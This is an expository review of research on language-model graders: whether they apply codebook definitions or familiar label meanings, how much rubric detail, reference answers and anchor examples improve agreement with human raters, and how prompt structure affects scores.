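When a model has a clear definition and doesn't apply it, missing knowledge can't explain the failure. Halterman and Keith (2024) give an example of why this matters in *Codebook LLMs*. One dataset of US protests includes rallies in support of a person or issue, while a scheme for coding political events explicitly excludes them from its protest category. A model that relied on the everyday meaning of "protest" would label a supportive rally the same way under both, so it would be wrong under one of them.

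A label's familiar meaning and its definition usually lead to the same answer, so ordinary accuracy scores rarely show which one a model used. To find out, researchers change the codebook and check whether the model's answers change as they should. The hunger-strike example from He and colleagues, who study the coding of political events, can illustrate three of these tests. The news report describes a 24-hour hunger strike by Salaheddine Sidhoum, an imprisoned Algerian human rights activist, against abuses by the security forces. Under the original codebook, the report's label is PROTEST.

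| Test | Change to the codebook | Correct answer for the hunger strike |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering | The categories appear in reverse or random order | PROTEST |
| Neutral names | Placeholders such as LABEL_1 replace the category names | The placeholder beside the protest definition |
| Swapped names | Each name moves to a different definition, and the protest definition is now called MOBILIZE | MOBILIZE |

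A grader that applies the definitions should pass all three tests. If reordering the entries changes its answers, their position is influencing the grader. A drop in accuracy with neutral names suggests that the grader had been relying partly on the original names, and the swap shows whether it follows the name or the definition when the two conflict. The fourth test suits yes/no criteria, which have no category name to swap. The researcher reverses what the criterion requires, which should turn a pass into a fail.

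Halterman and Keith used the first three tests as part of a set of seven, on codebooks they had put into a format meant for both people and machines. In another test, they added a note to a category saying that it does not apply if the document discusses an elephant, and added a sentence supporting elephants to the document. The model should reject the category only if both the note and the sentence are present, and it has to be right in all four combinations of having or omitting each. A model is unlikely to have learned anything in training that would help with such an arbitrary rule.

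The tests used the codebook on violence in Pakistan and four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, a rough measure of size. Three of the four could match a definition copied from the codebook to its label, so they could find the relevant text. All four were sensitive to the order of the categories. Only Mistral-7B and Llama-8B went on to the harder tests. Both did poorly on the elephant test and got worse when the names were neutral or swapped.

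Mistral-7B's errors on ordinary texts had a similar pattern. It labelled a sentence in favour of education funding as pro-welfare, although that category's entry included the words "This category excludes education." Its score rose when the definition was removed after the examples and clarifications, leaving only the category name. These are small models from 2023 and 2024, so the results show that the problem exists but not how common it is among current graders.

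### Better accuracy without reliable rule-following

He and colleagues, in their study of June 2026, asked whether a better codebook solves the problem. They gave four open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, 1,033 examples in which one political actor does something to another. The models chose among 15 categories with three levels of guidance:

| Guidance | Average macro F1 |
|---|---|
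| Category names only | 0.457 |
| Names and short definitions | 0.574 |
| Definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases | 0.633 |

All four models improved at each step. The gain was much smaller when He and colleagues scored only whether a model distinguished cooperation from conflict, with macro F1 rising from 0.893 to 0.914. Category names are enough for that distinction, but finer ones depend on rules, such as the rule that a promise of aid is AGREE and a delivery of aid is AID.

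An older system scored 0.824 on the same task. Its designers had turned the codebook into hand-written statements and a decision tree that handles the distinctions one at a time. The codebook therefore contains more usable information than the four models got from it, although the designers' knowledge also went into the tree.

He and colleagues used 312 of the examples for the rule-following tests. Reversing the order of the fullest codebook changed 21.2% of the models' answers, or about 66 per model. The models did not sample their answers at random, so chance variation between runs is an unlikely explanation. Accuracy barely moved, from 61.9% to 62.5%, because almost as many answers became wrong as became right. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would have missed the change, which could matter for a study of particular countries or kinds of event. With the shorter codebook, reversal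 changed 25.5% of answers, so the extra guidance made the answers only slightly more stable.

The test with neutral names gave a more favourable result. The models' F1 on these placeholders was 0.566 with short definitions and 0.519 with the fullest codebook, but 0.152 with one worked example per category and no full definitions. The models evidently do use definitions when the names are uninformative.

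Swapping the label names made the task much harder. F1 against the new mapping was 0.105 with short definitions and 0.081 with the fullest codebook. In one case, the label AID was given the definition of a threat, and the text reported that North Korea had threatened to shell a Christmas tree. The correct label was therefore AID, but the model answered THREATEN.

He and colleagues caution that their swap changed only the name at the head of each entry. The instructions, some of the definitions and the sample outputs still contained the old names. One instruction was still that a protest to make a request counts as PROTEST, so a model that answered PROTEST for the hunger strike might have been following its instructions. The fullest codebook had more of these leftover names, which may be why it did worse than the shorter one on both renaming tests. He and colleagues also did not give the altered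 codebooks to human coders, who would probably have found the contradictions confusing too.

In a later experiment, *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reassigned the definitions in three political codebooks and counted separately how often a model followed the new definition and how often it kept the old label.

| Texts | Mistral-7B follows definition | Mistral-7B keeps old label | Llama-3.3-70B follows definition | Llama-3.3-70B keeps old label |
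|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | 10.8% | 55.8% | 24.5% | 57.0% |
| Violence in Pakistan | 12.9% | 20.9% | 24.5% | 45.0% |
| Party manifestos | 3.2% | 30.3% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

The remaining answers matched neither. The figures for Mistral-7B are averages over ten rearrangements of 1,000 texts, while those for Llama come from a single rearrangement of 200. The larger model kept the old label more often than it followed the definition on all three sets of texts, so greater size alone did not remove the problem. Leftover names probably affect this experiment too, because Mishra and colleagues left the text of every entry unchanged, and some entries in the Pakistan codebook refer to other categories by name.

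Fine-tuning (further training on human-labelled examples) made models keep the old labels more often in all six combinations of model and codebook, by 4.6 to 29.4 percentage points. It improved their accuracy under the original codebook but did not reliably make them follow the new definitions. If a team fine-tunes a grader on old labels and later revises a definition, the grader may therefore keep applying the old one.

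Labelled examples in the prompt had a much stronger effect than definitions alone. When every category had a new name but the examples kept the old labels, Mistral-7B's F1 against the new mapping was at most 0.025. Relabelling the same examples to match raised it to between 0.485 and 0.704. So even this small model can use a familiar word in an unfamiliar sense, but it seems to need examples of that use.

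### Implausible definitions and realistic ones

Swapping labels is an artificial test, and a model may be right to resist it. A person who read that "protest" means sending food aid would suspect a mistake. *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues, 2025) tested models with deliberately wrong definitions in a task about whether one sentence follows from another. "Contradiction", for example, was defined to mean that the second sentence must be true if the first is. GPT-4 identified the conflict and declined to answer. LLaMA-3 answered, but the correlation between its answers and the true labels was only 0.08, compared with 0.36 when the definitions were correct. The results for Phi-3, a smaller model, hardly changed. Models therefore differ in how far a bad definition can mislead them.

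Rubric authors are more likely to use a definition that is reasonable but differs from the usual one. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, tested this with datasets that use different definitions of a toxic comment. In one, a comment must attack someone's identity, while in another any disruptive behaviour in a game counts. They asked nine models to explain in their own words what makes content toxic, then measured how similar each explanation was to a dataset's definition. Models with more similar explanations tended to label that dataset more accurately, with a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences between datasets.

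Adding definitions, examples or automatically improved prompts corrected only 34.8% of the errors that models made when given just the name of the task. Yet when Casanova and colleagues substituted a definition from another dataset, the labels shifted systematically and the models' reported confidence did not fall. A supplied definition therefore influences a model, but often not enough to change its initial judgement. Some of the uncorrected errors may be mistakes in the datasets' labels, in which case the model was right to keep its answer.

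### Reversing the answer or the criterion

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) examines how Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, applies the yes/no criteria from HealthBench as a grader.

They first trained a separate classifier to predict the grader's verdicts from the text of the criterion, without the answer or the conversation. Its balanced accuracy, which gives passes and fails equal weight, was between 0.80 and 0.88, compared with 0.50 for guessing. At first sight, this suggests that the grader decides largely from the criterion's text.

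But the classifier's success is weak evidence of a problem, because criteria differ in difficulty. A teacher can often predict which exam question most students will get wrong, and that doesn't mean the examiner ignores their answers. Bagaria and colleagues found that criteria the grader marked as unmet were longer on average, and that words such as "fails" and "not" were more common in them. Longer criteria probably demand more, and some HealthBench criteria describe mistakes, so a decent answer should not meet them.

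Bagaria and colleagues recognised this objection and ran two more experiments with matched pairs. In the first, another small model, Mistral-7B, wrote one answer to satisfy a criterion and one to violate it. Both answers had the same conversation and criterion, so differences in difficulty can't explain the results.

| Grader's verdicts | Share of 493 pairs |
|---|---|
| Passes the satisfying answer, fails the violating one | 37.7% |
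| Passes both | 21.7% |
| Fails both | 22.7% |
| Fails the satisfying answer, passes the violating one | 17.8% |

In other words, the grader passed 59% of the answers meant to satisfy the criterion and 40% of those meant to violate it, so it responded only weakly to the answers. Reliance on the rubric should produce the same verdict twice, so it doesn't easily explain the last row of the table. Mistral-7B may have failed to make some answers satisfy or violate the criterion as intended, although the researchers checked the pairs by hand. They also list a sampling temperature of 1.0 for all their models, which makes output partly random, so some verdicts might have changed on a second run even with the same answer.

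In the second experiment, the answer stayed the same and Mistral-7B reversed the criterion. The verdict flipped for only 16.8% of Gemma's answers and 32.2% of LLaMA's. These figures look worse than those for reversed answers, but they are harder to interpret. The grader failed 82.4% of Gemma's answers and 64.7% of LLaMA's on both versions of the criterion, which accounts for nearly all the unchanged verdicts.

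A grader can be right to fail an answer on both a criterion and its reversal. Suppose a criterion requires an answer to recommend a dose of 12.5 mg, and its reversal requires a different dose. An answer that mentions no dose fails both. The verdict has to flip only if the second criterion is a strict negation, such as "does not recommend 12.5 mg". The researchers checked that the intended meaning had been reversed, but such a reversal need not be a strict negation. The low flip rates may therefore make the grader's verdicts look less dependent on the criterion than they were. The experiment with reversed answers is better evidence because it doesn't have this problem.

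The size of the grader is another reason for caution. Bagaria and colleagues write that their findings do not reflect a limit of model capacity, but they tested only one grader, Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians on HealthBench's consensus criteria about as well as a typical physician did. It could hardly have done that if it distinguished good answers from bad ones as poorly as Qwen2.5-7B did.

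### Evidence from 2026 frontier models

None of these renaming or reversal experiments included a frontier model from 2026. The closest evidence comes from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), which lists typical errors by newer graders on research reports and programming tasks. One rubric required user-facing text to be in Chinese. DeepSeek V4 Pro applied a general norm instead and passed an answer in English because it matched the language of the user's request. Another rubric called for similar software tests to be combined. GPT-5.4 passed the work because some tests had been combined, but it missed others that still repeated one another.

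These examples show that newer models still make such errors, but not how often. GPT-5.4's mistake looks more like an incomplete check than a conflict between a definition and a familiar meaning. DeepSeek's mistake is closer to what the swap tests were designed to find, and unwritten knowledge can't explain it, because the rubric stated the requirement for Chinese.

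## How much detail does a rubric need?

A rubric can give a grader a bare scale, a short definition of each criterion, or a full description of what earns each score. More detail isn't always better, because models sometimes overlook a plain requirement, as DeepSeek V4 Pro did with the rule about Chinese, and long rubrics take time to write and cost more to run. Experiments that add or remove guidance can show which parts of a rubric change the scores.

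### Detail for human raters

Reviews of education research generally find that rubrics help people score consistently. Jonsson and Svingby's 2007 review is often cited for this, and Reddy and Andrade (2010), in *A review of rubric use in higher education*, conclude that rubrics can lead raters to "a relatively common interpretation" of students' work. These findings support using a rubric but don't establish how long it should be.

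Popham (1997), in *What's Wrong—and What's Right—with Rubrics*, criticized some rubrics as too general and others as so long that busy teachers ignore them. The general ones may describe the top level only as "a superior response to the task", which doesn't explain what makes a response superior. Popham also objected to criteria that fit only one task, because they don't help teachers plan lessons. His example is a test question that shows a cross-section of a vacuum bottle and asks which materials people had to invent before such bottles could become common. He recommended three to five criteria on one or two pages.

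However, he was concerned with teaching and offered no data. He conceded much of the case for detail in scoring, since raters are more likely to agree when the rules are more constraining, and task-specific criteria probably make scoring faster and more consistent. He advised authors to put teaching value ahead of agreement if they had to choose, but a benchmark author would put agreement first. A model grader also won't ignore a six-page rubric because of its length, although it may fail to apply all of it.

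*Confusing the Crowd* (Wu and Quinn, 2017) tested eight versions of the instructions for a paid online job, giving each version to 15 workers. The job was to extract information from a picture, so the results apply to grading only by analogy. The control version broke seven common rules of task design, and each of the others followed one of those rules. The longest version, which explained in detail what work the employer would accept, had 199 words, compared with an average of about 91 for the rest. The share of people who took the job after seeing this version was 45 percentage points lower than for the control, while accuracy differed by only 3 points.

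No version differed significantly from the control in accuracy, but with so few workers, only a gap of more than 32 points would have been significant. The other versions differed more from one another. Instructions that named the tool to use led to accuracy 50 points higher than instructions that only kept the questions independent, and instructions with examples led to accuracy 40 points higher than that same version. Many workers submitted a web address without shortening it as requested, and both additions addressed this mistake.

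Wu and Quinn also report that naming the tool beat the longest version by a significant 40 points. But their comparisons with the control imply a difference of at most 33 points, which would fall short of their threshold. The experiment therefore suggests that a short, well-aimed addition can help, but it doesn't show that long instructions make people less accurate.

### Descriptions of each score

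*Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz et al., 2024) tested how much guidance models need to rate texts as people do. It used eight collections of human-rated texts, including news summaries, stories and solutions to reasoning problems, with 34 criteria in total. One prompt asked only for a quality rating from 1 to 5. A second named the criterion, such as "Logicality", and a third added a definition and a description of each score. The table gives the average correlation between each model's scores and the human ratings.

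| Model grader | Quality only | Criterion named | Full descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Mistral | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

Across the six models, naming the criterion raised the average correlation from 0.30 to 0.34, and the full descriptions raised it only to 0.36. GPT-4 Turbo, the best grader, gained almost nothing from the descriptions. The small models Llama 3 8B and Mistral gained the most, and Phi-3 did worse with them.

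Yoshida (2025), in *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring*, found a similar pattern with 12,100 essays by learners of English. The full rubric had 375 words, a simplified version had 78, and a third prompt only asked for a rating from 0 to 5. Yoshida measured agreement with expert ratings by quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

For Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 70B, the full rubric beat the simplified one by less than 0.01. For GPT-4o-mini, the difference was not significant. All three models did better with either rubric than with none. But Gemini 1.5 Flash agreed less with the experts as the rubric grew, because it gave higher scores. None of the models graded especially well. Kappa was around 0.6, while Yoshida puts typical agreement between experts at 0.8 to 0.9.

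Descriptions of the middle scores may be especially easy to do without. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B as graders on a scale of 1 to 5. Their scores correlated with human ratings about as well when the rubric described only scores 1 and 5 as when it described all five.

All of these graders date from 2024 or earlier, so the results could reflect the limits of older models in using a long prompt. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and more detail still helped on some tasks but not on others. The shortest of its three prompts had minimal instructions, and the longest had scoring principles, a description of points on the scale, a reasoning procedure and examples. When the models rated how positive or negative a sentence was, their alpha with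 the human ratings was between 0.963 and 0.964 for all three prompts. When they rated how toxic a sentence was, alpha rose from 0.910 with the shortest prompt to 0.941 with the longest.

### The official answer

In these studies, "detail" mostly means a fuller description of quality. A rubric can also contain the correct answer. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) found that including the answer matters far more than a fuller description for exam questions.

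Lin used 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. A frontier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read the published exam documents and extracted a rubric for each question. Two cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, then wrote answers and graded them. Each worked at three levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through before it responds, making six graders in all. With the rubric, the graders were nearly interchangeable. The answer accounted for 95.6% of the variation in scores and the identity of the grader for 0.2%. Six costlier graders gave much the same scores.

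To find out which part of the rubric was responsible, Lin had the six cheaper graders mark 12 of the questions again with parts removed. The table shows reliability as an intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than from the graders. It also shows how far apart the graders placed the six model-written answers to a question, relative to the spread under the full rubric.

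| Guidance given to the grader | Intraclass correlation | Median spread between answers |
|---|---|---|
| Official answer, criteria and score levels | 0.880 | 100% |
| Official answer only | 0.888 | 114% |
| Neither | 0.628 | 68% |

Removing the criteria and score levels made almost no difference. Removing the official answer as well raised scores by 0.074 of full marks and sharply reduced reliability. Each grader's scores moved further from those the group had given with the full rubric. The graders also marked down the official answers themselves, which now averaged 0.957 of full marks. Reasoning effort began to matter too, presumably because a grader without the answer has to work it out. GPT-5.6 Luna's average distance from the full-rubric scores was 0.143 at low effort and 0.114 at high effort.

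Lin concludes that the official answer accounts for nearly all of a rubric's effect. This seems too broad, for three reasons. The figures for spread come from the five questions on which the answers differed enough to compare. Three of the 12 questions were essays for which the exam board publishes no official answer, so the "official answer only" condition gave graders no guidance on those questions. No human marker scored any of the answers. Lin's full-marks and empty answer sheets show that the graders could recognise the two ends of the scale, but not that they would agree with an examiner about the answers in between.

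It is hard to draw conclusions about rubric detail from the essays. One essay task had a rubric with 26 score levels, yet the six models' essays always scored within 0.04 of one another, whether graders had the full rubric or none. Lin's data don show whether the essays were equally good or the graders could not tell good prose from better prose.

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* gives criteria a larger role. Its tasks come from BIGGEN-Bench, a benchmark with detailed, hand-written criteria for tasks such as following instructions and using software tools. The figures are correlations with human ratings.

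| Guidance given to the grader | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.666 | 0.641 |
| Criteria only | 0.638 | 0.581 |
| Reference answer only | 0.591 | 0.555 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.346 |

Here, removing the criteria did more harm than removing the reference answer. But either one alone provided more than half the benefit of both, so they seem to contain much of the same information. A reference answer shows by example what a good response contains, and a specific criterion can state part of that directly. An exam question usually has a narrower range of acceptable answers than an open-ended task, so its official answer leaves less for the criteria to add. This would explain why Lin's graders did no worse without the criteria.

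In this second experiment, checking GPT-4o's consistency would not have revealed the problem. Over repeated runs, its alpha with itself was 0.908 with full guidance. With neither criteria nor a reference answer, it was still 0.896, even though the scores had moved well away from the human ratings.

### Facts, boundaries and familiar words

These results are compatible if detail helps when it supplies a fact or a boundary that the grader lacks, and adds little when it restates what a familiar word means. In the electronics shop example, the rubric needs to state the 30-day return limit and whether a reply that refuses the return without naming the limit earns 1 point or none, because a model has no other source for either. Defining "polite" as "courteous" would add little. This explanation is an inference, since none of the experiments were designed to test it, and it fits some of them better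 than others.

The evidence is strongest for facts. When Lin's graders no longer had the official answer, the spread of their scores on a mathematics question and a civics question that they could work out for themselves was 108% and 102% of what it had been. On questions whose answers they could check only against the official one, the spread fell to between 30% and 36% of its earlier size. The explanation predicts this pattern, but the evidence comes from only a handful of questions.

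Telling a grader that a top answer is logically correct gives it little help if it can't solve the problem and has no reference answer. Murugadoss and colleagues gave their graders no reference answers. For logical correctness, GPT-4 Turbo's scores had a correlation of 0.68 with the human ratings, compared with 0.34 for Llama 3 70B and 0.33 for Phi-3. The weaker models gave high scores to answers that people had marked as wrong.

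General criteria can fail to separate good answers from bad, and this also seems to be because they omit facts about the particular case. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) had several Qwen models compare a good and a bad reply to questions from HealthBench. The models graded with no rubric, with five general criteria such as accuracy and completeness, with 37 narrower criteria shared across many questions, or with criteria specific to the question. They chose the good reply most often with the question-specific criteria. With the more general ones, they often scored a tie because they judged that both replies met the requirements.

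The test made it easy for specific criteria to do well. Physicians wrote the good replies, and a model wrote the bad ones to satisfy criteria from unrelated questions. A bad reply could therefore be clear and thorough but address the wrong problem, and only a criterion about this patient's problem would reliably identify it as bad. Specific criteria might have a smaller advantage if both replies addressed the right problem.

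The effect of defining boundaries is harder to isolate, but several results suggest that it helps. Event coding improved with fuller guidance, which included a rule separating a promise of aid from its delivery. Murugadoss and colleagues found that full descriptions raised the correlation from 0.273 to 0.340 for one collection of stories and from 0.262 to 0.318 for another. One criterion for the first collection was "Logicality", which a model might take to mean sound argument. The definition narrows it to whether the story obeys common sense, and the score levels specify how many absurdities are acceptable. This narrowing plausibly produced some of the gain, but the averages cover several criteria and can't confirm it.

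Toxicity also needs a boundary, because people differ over where rudeness becomes toxic. The human raters in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study agreed less on toxicity (alpha 0.68) than on sentiment (0.86), and only the models' toxicity scores improved with more detailed prompts. The longer prompts included scored examples from the same pool of human ratings, so the models could see where these raters set the boundary. The examples alone might have been enough to produce the improvement. Some of it may also have come from clarifying a confusing scale, since models overrated toxicity when asked to use a range of −3 to 3, and longer prompts reduced that error.

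In another task, the same models checked whether answers to difficult exam questions were correct. Every prompt included the correct answer, and extra detail rarely changed accuracy, which averaged 96.5%. But with detailed prompts, the share of errors that were wrong answers marked correct fell by 28.9 percentage points. So a fuller description can still change how strict a grader is, even when the grader has the correct answer. The size of the shift is uncertain because a grader with that accuracy makes only about 21 mistakes in 600, and the reference verdicts used to score the graders came partly from their own majority verdicts.

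Fluency is the clearest example of a familiar word that models rated no better when given a longer definition. In Murugadoss and colleagues' study, the correlation with human ratings of fluency was 0.310 with a prompt to rate quality in general, 0.314 when the prompt named fluency and 0.312 when it described each score. The researchers also rated texts without any prompt, using perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model, and the correlation was 0.430. The models evidently had information about fluency that none of the prompts drew out.

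Yoshida's essays seem to fit the explanation too. The top level of the simplified rubric requires "clear organization, strong examples, smooth flow, and excellent language use", and a model would probably learn little from a longer description of those qualities. The improvement over having no rubric could come from the model learning roughly where the middle of the scale is.

But Yoshida's measure of agreement could also have hidden a benefit of the full rubric. The experts' ratings were available only as low, medium or high, so Yoshida converted model scores of 0 to 2 to low, 3 to medium, and 4 and 5 to high. If the full rubric helped a model distinguish a 4 from a 5, or a 1 from a 2, the results could not show it. They are good evidence that 78 words are enough to sort essays into three groups, but much weaker evidence that 78 words are enough for a six-point scale.

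Some boundaries between scores are also difficult to put into a rubric. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that, within a rubric, models agree most closely with human raters when a score's description refers to something visible in the text. They agree less when the description's meaning seems to depend on the raters' habits or on the wider set of texts. For example, people who score learners' essays may judge "good" relative to other learners, while a model takes the word literally. Adding adjectives to the rubric would not fix this, though adding information about the other essays might. The paper cautions that models may also share assumptions from training or tend to avoid top scores, and that its data can't separate these causes.

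### When more detail makes a grader worse

Some results suggest that including every detail just in case can make a rubric work less well. When Murugadoss and colleagues added full descriptions to the names of the criteria, the correlation with human ratings fell from 0.444 to 0.339 for insightfulness and from 0.436 to 0.330 for metacognition. These ideas are hardly more familiar than fluency, so the distinction between new and familiar information doesn't explain the losses. The descriptions may have matched the human raters' own understanding less well than the names alone did.

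Among the listed content criteria, full descriptions helped most on harmlessness, where they raised the correlation from 0.749 to 0.928. This gain is also weak evidence, because perplexity had a correlation of exactly 1.000 on the same criterion. A perfect result from such a crude measure suggests that there were very few examples.

Length itself may be a problem for some models. Yoshida suggests this explains Gemini 1.5 Flash's decline, since other research has found that long prompts can weaken a model's reasoning or make it follow instructions less closely. The experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of content, because the full rubric had more of both. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that Huynh and colleagues found that added context tends to improve agreement between people and models, while greater complexity reduces it. An author who simply adds text can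 easily confuse the two.

The running cost of a more detailed rubric is easier to predict. Yoshida's full rubric roughly doubled the length of the prompt compared with having no rubric, while the simplified one added about a quarter. The full rubric's additional 297 words raised kappa by less than 0.01 for three of the four models and made the fourth model's scores worse.

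## Which changes of form bring human and model scores closer?

Graders can get the same guidance in different forms. The criteria may come with or without anchor examples, in one prompt or several, and with two score levels or six, and there are different ways to combine the scores. Huynh and colleagues tested several of these choices on two kinds of work, with two model graders from 2024, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B.

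Some of the work was school essays, with one set of persuasive essays and two sets of answers about a reading passage. Trained raters had given each essay an overall score, and a later project had added scores on four or five criteria, such as organization and word choice. The rest was 250 replies that language models had written to 50 instructions. Three experts rated each reply from 1 to 5 and answered yes/no questions about it, such as whether every chapter in a list had a description. Kendall's tau measured agreement by comparing how the answers were ranked, not the scores themselves.

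All the human scores came from existing datasets, from raters who had used the original rubrics. Huynh and colleagues edited only the model's version. Their experiment therefore tests giving people the original rubric and the model an edited version of it. It doesn't show whether giving both the same revised rubric would bring their scores closer, because the new text might have changed the human scores too.

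### Anchor examples and context

The edited essay rubric differed from the original in three ways. The model scored each criterion in a separate request, so it couldn't see its other scores. It received three anchor essays with high, medium and low human scores. It also received more context from the human raters' guidelines, such as that an unfinished essay should earn a score for the work the student completed.

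For word choice in the persuasive essays, GPT-4o's tau with human raters was 0.439 when it scored all the criteria in one call, 0.452 when it scored each criterion in a separate call, and 0.554 with the edited rubric. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from the examples and context in the edited rubric. GPT-4o shows the same pattern on average across all 13 essay criteria, but Llama does not.

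| Model grader | All criteria in one call | Separate calls | Separate calls, examples and context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.549 | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.574 | 0.603 | 0.598 |

Separate calls improved Llama's agreement with human raters, but adding examples and context did not improve it further on average. For persuasive essays, the examples and context made agreement significantly worse than separate calls alone on three of the five criteria: word choice, organization and sentence fluency. Tau for word choice fell from 0.547 to 0.507. Llama may have had less to gain, since its tau for word choice without examples was already about as high as GPT-4o's with them. The experiment can't separate the effect of the examples from that of the added context, because the edited rubric always had both.

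A short set of anchor examples sometimes works better than a long one. For overall scores, the original essay rubrics had between 10 and 18 examples, and Huynh and colleagues also tried them with three. With three, GPT-4o's tau fell from 0.437 to 0.387 on the persuasive essays and from 0.695 to 0.687 on one set of passage answers, but rose from 0.629 to 0.644 on the other. Only the two rubrics where tau fell had explanations of their examples' scores, so the explanations may have made the longer sets useful. The third rubric was also the only prompt-specific one, which could equally explain the difference.

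Examples probably need to resemble the work being scored. Huynh and colleagues added examples to the yes/no questions about instruction following, but took them from other instructions with different questions. GPT-4o's tau rose only from 0.464 to 0.471, and Llama's fell from 0.445 to 0.426. A reply to an unrelated instruction can show a grader little more than how strict to be, whereas an anchor essay on the same topic shows where a 3 ends and a 4 begins.

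In *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared criteria with and without short examples in brackets, such as the name of a relevant study or policy. Their benchmark has 101 research questions and 2,593 criteria, all written by people, and nine annotators judged 303 reports by AI research agents against the criteria. With the examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro's macro F1 against the annotators was 1 to 4 percentage points higher. The gain is small, but it appeared for all three research agents, on both a two-level and a three-level scale.

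### One call or several

Separate calls made almost no difference to GPT-4o on essays, but a very large one on instruction following.

| What the model did | Tau, GPT-4o | Tau, Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Answered all yes/no questions in one call | 0.167 | 0.166 |
| Answered each question in a separate call | 0.464 | 0.445 |
| Gave one overall score | 0.536 | 0.470 |
| Gave one overall score, with three examples | 0.585 | 0.578 |

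When the models answered all the questions in one call, they leaned heavily towards "yes". With separate calls, their answers were distributed more like the human answers. Huynh and colleagues attribute the lean towards "yes" to confirmation bias, in which an early judgement influences later ones. A grader that has already rated a reply as good may overlook the one requirement the reply fails to meet.

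The essay results partly support this explanation. When GPT-4o scored everything in one call, it agreed better with people on the first two criteria and worse on the last two for both sets of passage answers, but not for the persuasive essays. An essay scale with several levels may also let a biased grader distinguish good work from bad to some extent, which is impossible when it answers "yes" to every question in a long run.

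### One overall score or a score for each criterion

The table's 0.536 for one overall score and 0.464 for separate criteria are not directly comparable, so they don't establish that one overall score works better. The first compares GPT-4o's scores with people's ratings from 1 to 5, and the second apparently compares them with people's yes/no answers. Huynh and colleagues use a version of tau that can't reach 1 with the yes/no answers, because those tie constantly and the model's scores almost never do. Each model score is an average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, so it is usually a fraction. If half of the human answers were "yes", a model that ordered the replies perfectly would have a tau of only about 0.71.

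Another of their comparisons avoids this problem by using people's overall ratings as the standard throughout. When GPT-4o judged each criterion in a separate call, the share of criteria it judged a reply to have met had a tau of 0.474 with those ratings, compared with 0.34 when it judged them all in one call. GPT-4o's own overall score was the closest, at 0.536. The order was the same for Llama. So to reproduce an overall human rating, asking the model for one seems to work at least as well as building it up from criteria.

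Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, reach a similar conclusion more forcefully. For the research organization RAND, they tested four OpenAI models and Claude 3.5 Haiku on four sets of expert-scored work. In the single-rubric method, the model read the whole original rubric and gave one score. In criteria decomposition, another model, o4-mini, first turned the rubric into a tree of criteria and subcriteria, and an algorithm chose the weights. A third method, for rubrics that were already lists, scored one item per call and added the scores. The table shows the error averaged over the five models. Error is the average distance from the expert score as a share of the scale's range, so 0.10 is half a point on a scale of 1 to 6.

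| Work | Single rubric | Split into criteria or items |
|---|---|---|
| 235 student essays | 0.129 | 0.156 (criteria tree) |
| 596 replies to harmful requests | 0.119 | 0.257 (criteria tree) |
| 48 answers about biology techniques | 0.168 | 0.146 (one item at a time) |
| Agents' attempts to order DNA | 0.058 | 0.092 (one item at a time) |

The criteria tree had a higher error than the single rubric for every model on both collections, although for GPT-4.1 on essays the difference was only 0.002. Scoring one item at a time did better on the biology answers, where a rubric could have up to 22 items. The gain came from the three cheaper models, mostly from Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose error fell from 0.263 to 0.155. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did slightly worse. With only 48 answers, most of these differences could be chance, but it is plausible that a weaker model fails to apply every item in a long list.

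Dev and colleagues recommend the single rubric as the default and report that it reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points. However, the baselines in that comparison were older or smaller models that also used a single rubric, so the reduction is better evidence about the choice of model than about the simplicity of the rubric. The evidence against splitting is in the table, where the differences are mostly smaller.

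The RAND study and the gains from Huynh and colleagues' edited rubric conflict less than they appear to, for several reasons:

- **The target.** Most of the gains for edited rubrics are in agreement on single criteria, such as word choice. RAND measured only how close the final score came to an expert's overall score.
- **The author of the criteria.** People wrote the essay criteria that Huynh and colleagues used, and other people had scored the essays on them. A model wrote RAND's criteria trees, so a bad tree and a bad idea would look the same in the results.
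- **The weights.** RAND's algorithm tuned the weights on 85 synthetic examples, which may not have resembled the real work.
- **The measure.** RAND's error measure penalizes a grader that is consistently too strict, and tau does not.

The last two points may help explain the poor result on harmful requests. The human score there is the number of raters, from 0 to 3, who judged that the model had complied. A weighted average of many subcriteria will often land between the extremes, even when all three raters agreed. That could raise the error without changing the order of the replies much.

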